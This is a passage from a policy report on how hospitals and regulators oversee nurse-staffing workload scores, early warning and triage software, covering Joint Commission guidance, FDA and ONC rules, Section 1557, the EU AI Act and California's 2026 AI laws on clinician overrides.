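Colorado also requires staffing committees. Briggs (2022), in *Colorado Gov. Passes Law to Protect Nurse but May Not Enforce It*, reported that hospitals had to form them by September 1, 2022, or risk fines, and questioned whether the state would enforce the law. Washington passed a law on minimum hospital staffing in April 2023, a year after a bill to cap patients per nurse failed in the state Senate. According to the Everett Herald's *Providence nurses* (2023), the law takes full effect only in 2027, so it is too early to fully assess its enforcement.

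### The Joint Commission's AI guidance

While state laws give frontline staff some formal power over staffing, national guidance on AI committees leaves their role largely to each hospital. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, began working with the Coalition for Health AI, a nonprofit, in June 2025. They published Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* that September. The guidance has seven elements:

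- policies and governance
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- quality monitoring
- confidential reporting of safety events
- assessment of risk and bias
- education and training

Hospitals should put someone with technical expertise in charge of AI and keep the governing board informed about its use and results. The oversight group could include executives, clinical and operations experts, safety staff, and representatives of affected staff and patients. This membership is optional, so a hospital can follow the guidance without giving a bedside nurse a seat or a vote.

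Following the advice on buying software, a hospital considering a workload score should ask the vendor how it tested the tool and whether it will adjust or validate the tool using a representative local sample. The hospital and vendor should agree during contract negotiations on who monitors the tool, and the hospital needs a way to report errors to the vendor and learn about updates.

Fenwick's *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* describes the recommendations as voluntary and nonbinding. In 2026, CHAI published detailed playbooks for putting them into practice, and the Joint Commission launched a certification program based on five areas, including governance and monitoring. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* reports that more than 100 health care organizations collaborated on the playbooks.

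The certification is also voluntary, and organizations can apply without Joint Commission accreditation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. It assesses how an organization manages AI and does not validate any product. A certified hospital could therefore have a sound committee and still use a tool that underestimates workload.

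Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certification. It says it evaluates and monitors AI tools for safety, performance, risks and possible bias. A nurse disputing a workload score could ask whether that monitoring includes staffing software and whether anyone has compared the software's scores with patients' needs.

### HCA's account of its AI governance

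HCA has described a committee that covers much more than clinical software. In the American Hospital Association podcast *HCA’s AI-Driven Patient Safety Evolution, Part 2*, HCA's chief quality officer, Randy Fagin, says that clinical leaders take part along with leaders from operations, finance, marketing, development and supply chain. They rank proposed uses of AI by risk and opportunity. Fagin considers it critical to involve frontline staff early and says HCA aims to support human decisions, especially clinical ones, rather than replace them.

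He gives nurse staffing as an example. Managers vary widely in how they staff units and how long it takes them, and software can reduce both the variation and the work. He expects software to eventually match nurses' skills and experience with the kinds of patients on a unit during a given shift.

Reducing variation helps when managers make inconsistent decisions about similar patients, but it can do harm when the variation reflects real differences in need. If two units have 20 patients each, and one manager schedules an extra nurse because half her patients have dementia, software that uses only patient numbers would make the schedules more consistent by removing that nurse. The matching that Fagin describes could prevent this, but only if the software's data captured the patients' need for supervision.

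Fagin also does not say who can stop a tool. He does not describe a vote for bedside nurses or a procedure for suspending a program that schedules too few staff. HCA may have such a procedure that did not come up in the short podcast conversation. But involving nurses early in a project does not settle who can correct a schedule after launch, which is the main disagreement over Timpani.

### How staffing software can escape review

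The Joint Commission's guidance defines health AI broadly enough to include scheduling and hospital operations, but its section on quality monitoring begins with a recommendation about "AI-enabled clinical tools". The section also recommends checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often, while "tools that simply help with administrative or documentation tasks can be checked periodically".

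A hospital can adopt a workload score without anyone checking whether it is right, even when every committee follows its own procedures. Suppose the operations department buys one to save managers time. On the form for new software, the department correctly answers that the product does not diagnose or treat patients. The vendor explains that the tool adds points under fixed rules, so the AI committee decides that the tool is outside its remit. The staffing committee discusses the number of nurses but never sees the scoring rules. After a patient falls, the quality committee sees the incident report but not the score.

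California's yearly review closes part of this gap because it covers the classification system whether or not the system uses AI. A scheduler such as Timpani could still fall outside that review if it forecasts patient numbers without classifying patients. Another rule that may help, in the California Code of Regulations, requires hospital committees that address issues affecting nursing care to include registered nurses, among them nurses who provide direct care. The rule would seem to cover an AI committee that reviews staffing software, though it does not give the nurses a veto.

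A hospital can avoid most of the problem by classifying software by the consequences of its errors, regardless of which department buys it. The Joint Commission's guidance recommends a similar test for monitoring, based on how directly a tool affects patients' care and how much harm its errors could do. A workload score can determine whether a nurse is available to answer a patient's call. The English research linking days with registered nurse shortages to higher mortality is a good reason to treat such a tool as high risk.

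### Whether committees change staffing or safety

New York's enforcement figures are weak evidence of whether staffing committees work. More citations could mean hospitals got worse, staff complained more or regulators investigated more thoroughly. The law requires the state to report complaints, investigations and their costs each year, but not whether nursing hours rose or patient harm fell.

A before-and-after comparison would also have to separate the effect of the committees from that of the state's other staffing rules. Hospitals had to start following their first committee plans in January 2023. That June, New York adopted a regulation requiring at least one nurse for every two patients in critical care. If staffing in intensive care units improved after that, the required ratio may be the cause. The committees' effect would be easier to isolate in general wards, especially if researchers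 compared them with similar wards in a state that made no changes over the same period.

UCLA's chart reviews are more direct evidence that a committee can find faults in an acuity tool. But finding an error improves staffing only if the hospital corrects the score and then supplies the additional nurses. Evaluators of a classification or AI committee could record, for each error it finds, how long the correction took and how many nursing hours it added.

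The Joint Commission's certification is too new for there to be much evidence of its effect on patient outcomes. Hospitals that seek it early may already have been safer and better organized, so a simple comparison with other hospitals could make the program look more effective than it is.

### Bedside nurses' vote and management's final say

Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, worries that developers create clinical tools without nurses' input and that nurses do not govern them. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), he says a project to redesign an emergency department needs both a specialist in nursing software and a triage nurse. The specialist understands how an alert moves through the EHR, and the triage nurse knows what happens when it interrupts an assessment.

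The same reasoning applies to workload scores. A software specialist may see that the tool includes a field for irrigation, but a nurse who does the work knows that irrigation means returning to the room every 15 minutes. A vote also gives managers a reason to deal with her objection before launch. If she can only advise, they can buy the tool without addressing it.

Hospitals have practical reasons to involve her early. Chris DeRienzo, a physician executive at the American Hospital Association, recalls on the podcast with Fagin that his former health system spent nine months building a model to predict readmissions. Its intended users then said they did not need or want it, and winning them over took another nine months.

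One argument for giving management the final say is that managers are responsible for the whole hospital. A nurse on one unit can see that it needs more staff, but not always that another unit needs them more. Managers also have to meet the payroll and answer to regulators if a unit closes. Frontline committee members may favor higher acuity scores because higher scores bring more colleagues, just as finance officers may favor lower ones. *NY law requires hospitals to develop and submit clinical staffing plans* (Caffera and Cohen, 2021), written by two lawyers at a firm that advises employers, portrays New York's law as state intrusion into business operations through "union-like" committees.

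Extra staffing requirements can also reduce the number of patients a hospital accepts. When California introduced staffing ratios for psychiatric hospitals in June 2026, beds closed in at least four counties in the first week, according to Holland & Knight. Hospitals had warned that more than 800 beds would close if the rules took effect in January. Nurses' organizations saw the ratios as an important safety measure, and the closures are not evidence that the previous staffing was safe. But because of such closures, someone has to weigh better care for current patients against access for others.

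These arguments support management's control of the budget more than its control of the score. The score estimates how much nursing a patient needs, a factual question on which bedside nurses have knowledge that executives lack, while setting the budget is a decision about money and risk. A hospital could let a committee on which bedside nurses have an equal vote decide whether a tool is accurate enough to use, and leave the staffing budget to management. If the corrected score then indicated a need for five nurses and the hospital supplied four, management would have to record that it had chosen to staff below the estimated need.

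## What regulators require

A vendor can sell an American hospital a workload score without first showing any federal regulator that the score is accurate. Early warning scores and triage tools formally face stricter rules because they influence the diagnosis and treatment of individual patients. California is an exception because it requires hospitals to review the accuracy of their patient classification systems every year. Elsewhere, the rules for a tool depend mostly on its stated purpose and whether it learned from data, not on how much harm a wrong score could do.

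### FDA's test for medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. Two of these exclusions, for clinical decision support and for administrative support of a health care facility, matter for acuity tools.

Decision-support software is exempt only if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

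1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a continuous heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgment.
4. It lets her check the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely mainly on the software.

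Tools for urgent decisions usually fail the fourth condition. FDA reasons that a professional making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to check how the software reached its answer. FDA also cites automation bias.

The exclusion for administrative software has no comparable conditions. The statute's examples, quoted in FDA's *Step 2*, include appointment schedules, business analytics and admissions, but not nurse staffing. FDA's own examples of software that is not a device include apps that manage doctors' shifts. A score that managers use to set the number of nurses is therefore probably administrative software, even though a low score can leave patients without care. If a vendor also marketed the score as a way to spot deteriorating patients, FDA could treat that function as a device and review it separately.

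The law lets FDA bring exempt decision support software back under regulation if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. That power does not extend to administrative software, so Congress would probably have to change the law before FDA could require approval of workload scores. FDA must still report to Congress on the health risks and benefits of the excluded software, and its *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024) covers administrative support.

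### What FDA changed in January 2026

FDA revised its guidance on decision support software on January 6, 2026, and issued a minor correction on January 29. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), the 2022 version required software to offer more than one recommendation to avoid regulation. FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The new guidance also no longer strictly rules out risk scores.

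FDA still regulates programs that make urgent predictions. It would not enforce its device requirements against a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicted a heart problem in the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it as a device. The revision therefore changes little for most early warning scores.

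Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that some of its conditions had no basis in the statute and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA made the changes without seeking public comment, which is unusual for a revision of this size. Nurses and patients' groups had no formal chance to respond beforehand.

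### Early warning and triage tools under the FDA test

FDA's examples of software it considers a device include two that closely resemble tools many hospitals use. One analyzes hourly pulse and oxygen readings and alerts a professional to signs of deterioration. The other analyzes patient information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and triggers an alert.

By that standard, Epic's Deterioration Index and sepsis model also look like devices, but neither had FDA clearance when hundreds of hospitals adopted them. A vendor could argue that clinicians can see which factors raised a patient's score. FDA would presumably answer that clinicians have no time to check those factors during an emergency. The guidance is not binding, so the disagreement affects a vendor in practice only if FDA takes action.

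NEWS2 is harder to classify. A nurse can add up its points by hand, and FDA generally does not consider routine vital signs a pattern when they are taken at separate bedside visits. Software that only calculates the total might therefore qualify for the exemption, but software that also has an alarm and tells staff to act immediately probably would not.

The FDA has reviewed some early warning tools. It cleared CLEWICU, which predicts deterioration in intensive care, in 2021. In 2024 it cleared eCART and authorized Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates the risk of sepsis. To clear CLEWICU and eCART, the FDA required their makers to show that each product was substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but not that it saved lives.

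FDA's examples of devices include a triage algorithm that indicates whether to transfer a patient to a major stroke center. Software that suggests an Emergency Severity Index level is probably a device too, because it also supports an urgent decision. Viz.ai's ContaCT, a triage product that FDA authorized in 2018, analyzes brain scans for suspected strokes and notifies a specialist, but it does not assign a level of urgency to everyone who arrives.

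### Disclosure duties for certified health records

A second federal agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies EHRs. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to avoid Medicare payment cuts, so the major vendors seek it. In its HTI-1 rule, ONC (2024) required developers of certified software to disclose information about the predictive tools they supply. The deadline was December 31, 2024, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024).

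ONC calls these disclosures a "model card". They cover the tool's intended use, its known risks, the data used to train it and how it was tested outside the setting where it was developed, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Users must be able to open a plain-language version in the software. A nurse on a cancer ward, for example, could check whether a sepsis model's training data included patients like hers. But the rule sets no minimum accuracy, so a developer can comply even if the model performs poorly, as long as the disclosures are accurate.

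HTI-1 defines a predictive tool as one that derives relationships from training data. Neither NEWS2 nor a workload score that adds up points chosen by people meets this definition. The rule therefore probably gives Kaiser nurses no way to find out how many points Epic's tool assigns to bladder irrigation. The rule could cover a machine-learning workload model if the EHR vendor supplied it, because the definition is not limited to clinical decisions.

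ONC has proposed removing the model card requirement. Its proposed rule, HTI-5, would eliminate 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revise seven, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, which still listed the rule as a proposal in August 2026. The disclosure duties remain in force unless ONC finalizes the rule. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT* reports that ONC has declined to pursue some violations of HTI-1, but only those tied to a deadline of January 1, 2026, a year after the model card deadline.

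ONC's reasons for proposing to remove the model card requirement include a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. A hospital committee deciding whether to buy or keep a tool has more time to read a model card than a busy nurse, who may well never open one. Without the requirement, the committee would have to negotiate for the same information in each contract.

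### Section 1557 and discrimination by software

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, which includes nearly every hospital. A rule published in the Federal Register (2024) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. They had to comply by May 1, 2025, according to the American College of Radiology.

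The rule applies to tools whether or not they use AI. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* explains that it also covers paper flowcharts used for triage. The duty clearly covers a sepsis model that uses age as an input. A hospital could investigate differences like the Tufts finding that Epic's model missed more sepsis cases in younger patients.

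Looking only at a tool's inputs can miss serious bias. The care-management algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues, for example, did not use race.

Workload scores are probably outside this duty, which is limited to tools that support clinical decisions affecting patient care. The rule's preamble excludes staffing activities unrelated to such decisions, but a nurse could argue that a score used to assign one-to-one observation is related to them. The general ban on discrimination still applies to the hospital's care, whatever software it uses. If a score left out the extra time needed to work through an interpreter, for example, patients who do not speak English might receive less nursing than others with the same needs.

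A federal court struck down the 2024 rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. The duty concerning decision-support tools survived, and the federal health department announced in June that the rule's core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026). Enforcement is less certain. The American College of Radiology noted in 2025 that the department had taken down several compliance resources and undergone a major reorganization.

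### Medicare's conditions on nurse staffing

Hospitals that treat Medicare patients must meet federal conditions of participation. One condition requires them to have enough registered nurses, licensed practical nurses and other staff to care for all patients as needed. A registered nurse must be immediately available when any patient needs one, and a registered nurse must assign each patient's care according to the patient's needs and the skills of the available staff. The conditions set no general nurse-to-patient ratio and do not require an acuity tool.

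Under federal instructions, inspectors check that written staffing schedules match the number and acuity of the patients. They also consider the layout of the hospital, the experience of the staff and how much help nurses get from aides and clerks. The instructions contain no procedure for testing staffing software.

An inspector who relies on the tool's acuity scores can miss a staffing shortage, as can happen with California's shift records. Interviewing nurses and reviewing a few patients' care would be more likely to reveal it. A hospital that fails a Medicare condition usually has to submit a correction plan and can eventually lose its Medicare payments, so a finding of inadequate staffing can have serious consequences even if nobody examined the score.

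### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, imposes extra duties on high-risk systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes triaging patients in emergency health care. An AI tool that sorts patients in an EU emergency department is therefore high-risk whether or not it is also a medical device.

Machine-learning early warning scores usually count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an independent assessment before sale, and EU device rules generally require one for software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

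A workload score that only estimates hours of care does not clearly fit either category. The Act's employment provisions cover AI that allocates tasks according to workers' behavior or personal traits, so they might apply to software that matches individual nurses to patients or shifts. Tools such as NEWS2 that only carry out rules written by people are not AI under the Act, but they may still be medical devices.

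Developers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, use suitable data, test accuracy and design the system so that a person can disregard its output. Hospitals have to assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. They must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace, so nurses have a right to be notified, which no US federal rule gives them.

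These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses, which include triage systems, and from August 2027 for regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The existing rules for medical devices continue to apply.

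### State laws on overriding software and giving notice

Many of the new state laws on health care AI concern insurers rather than hospitals. Maryland now requires health insurers to report each quarter whether they used AI or other software in decisions to deny coverage, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Texas requires health care providers to tell patients when AI is used in their care, but a nurse does not learn from that disclosure how a score works or whether she may override it.

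California did the most in 2026 to protect clinicians' judgment. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on September 30, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026), hospitals must take reasonable steps to preserve licensed professionals' ability to use their own independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care. Hospitals also may not let AI independently perform clinical work that legally requires a license.

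The law covers AI that aids clinical decisions about "timing of care, diagnosis, or treatment". Machine-learning early warning and triage tools fit that description. A workload score probably does not, although nurses could argue that understaffing delays care. Sheppard describes the law's exemption for scheduling as covering patients' appointments, not nurses' shifts, so the exemption does not settle whether the law covers workload scores.

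Legislators weakened AB 1979 before passing it. The California Assembly's *AB 1979 (Bonta)* (2026) describes an April version that would have banned clinical decisions based solely on software output. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies opposed the bill because its definition of AI could cover widely used tools that were already regulated. After Newsom signed it, World Journal's *加州新法 禁AI獨立執行醫療任務 須確保由專業人員判斷決策* described the hospital association as neutral.

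World Journal also reported that it was unclear whether the law prohibits any tool now in use. One possible test case is a screening tool at Kaiser. The National Union of Healthcare Workers complained to state and federal authorities in July that an algorithm there recommended levels of care for mental health patients without oversight by a licensed clinician. Kaiser did not respond to questions about the complaint but said that clinicians, not AI, make its care decisions.

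AB 2575 would have given nurses more specific protection, but Newsom vetoed it. The California Nurses Association and the state's labor federation sponsored the bill, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Hospitals would have had to tell staff in writing about each decision-support system, including that they could override it. The California Assembly's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026) describes a version that allowed workers to override a system whenever they judged it appropriate for the patient. The version in the California Legislature's *Bill Text* allowed an override only if they judged it necessary to meet the standard of care or comply with the law.

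The bill would also have banned retaliation and stopped developers and hospitals from citing a clinician's failure to override the software as a defense against liability. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill's "solely based on" standard of proof was impractical and that the labor commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge them.

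Hospitals had argued that the bill would protect bad overrides as well as good ones. In *AB 2575 (Ortega) — Oppose* (2026), the California Hospital Association argued that a hospital might face a retaliation complaint if it disciplined a nurse who ignored a correct sepsis alert and the patient died. This concern about discipline is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to telling nurses that they may override a score. A narrower bill could require that notice and protect good-faith overrides while still letting hospitals review clinical mistakes.

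Two other California laws fill part of the gap. SB 503, also in force from January 2027, requires developers of clinical AI to give hospitals documentation on training data, performance and possible bias, so California hospitals would keep access to much of this information even if ONC abolished model cards. It also requires hospitals to monitor the tools' effects. From July 2027, SB 947 bars employers from disciplining or firing someone on the basis of software output alone, which could help a nurse whose record of overrides counts against her.

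Similar bills elsewhere have made little progress. Senator Edward Markey introduced the federal Right to Override Act in October 2025. It would require employers to allow timely overrides, protect clinicians from retaliation and limit the sharing of data that identifies who overrode a tool. According to congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act*, there had been no further action on the bill by May 2026, and override records could still be disclosed in malpractice cases. In Illinois, a bill to keep decision support under registered nurses' control went to the House Rules Committee in February 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* (2026). Under the bill, nurses could also be disciplined for violating its AI rules.

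### Whether tools should need approval before use

Nurses' unions want regulators to require evidence of safety before a hospital uses clinical or staffing software. Their case is supported by the timing of the Michigan study that exposed weaknesses in Epic's first sepsis model, which came out three years after Epic released the model. If Epic had needed approval first, a regulator could have asked for evidence of safety before patients depended on the model.

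Approval would also reduce duplicated work. A regulator could require the vendor to pay for one good study that every customer can use, including small independent hospitals that may not have an analyst who can test their models.

Hospitals and vendors object to the cost and delay of pre-market approval. In its letter opposing AB 2575, the California Hospital Association argued that compliance costs fall hardest on hospitals with the least money, and that argument also applies to pre-market approval. The association also complained that disclosure forms designed for modern AI make little sense for older systems, and an approval process designed for machine learning could create the same problem for a simple points scale. If approval made new software slow or expensive to introduce, hospitals might keep worse tools for longer, as many did with Epic's first sepsis model after a better version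 came out. FDA can reduce this problem by approving certain planned updates in advance.

A national approval also cannot show that a tool works at a particular hospital. Each hospital would still need to validate the tool locally, and staff might skip that step if they took approval as proof of accuracy.

The case for approval is stronger for early warning and triage tools than for workload scores. Researchers can check whether patients flagged as low-risk later deteriorated, and the FDA already considers many of these tools devices, so enforcing existing rules would give the unions much of what they want. For workload, a regulator would first have to choose a reference standard, and existing tools produce widely different estimates of the hours of care the same patients need. It would be quicker to require vendors to publish their scoring rules and hospitals to test them locally, which would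 also let nurses see whether a tool counts the work they do. Neither approach would force a hospital to supply the number of nurses needed according to a corrected score.

### Which rules apply to which tools

| Rule | Workload score | Early warning score | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Probably not, if used only for staffing | Yes for most software that gives urgent alerts; unclear for a simple calculator | Probably, if software suggests the level |
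| HTI-1 disclosure (ONC proposes to remove it) | Only if it learned from data and the EHR vendor supplies it | Yes, if it learned from data and the EHR vendor supplies it | Yes, if it learned from data and the EHR vendor supplies it |
| Section 1557 duty on decision-support tools | Probably not | Yes, if it uses a trait such as age | Yes, if it uses a trait such as age, even on paper |
| Medicare staffing conditions | Indirectly: staffing must be adequate, but nobody has to test the score | No specific requirement | No specific requirement |
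| EU AI Act | Usually not | From August 2028, if it is AI and a device that needs independent assessment | From December 2027, if it is AI |
| California's AB 1979 and SB 503 | Probably not | From January 2027, if it is AI | From January 2027, if it is AI |
| California's classification rules | Yes, if part of the hospital's classification system | No | No |
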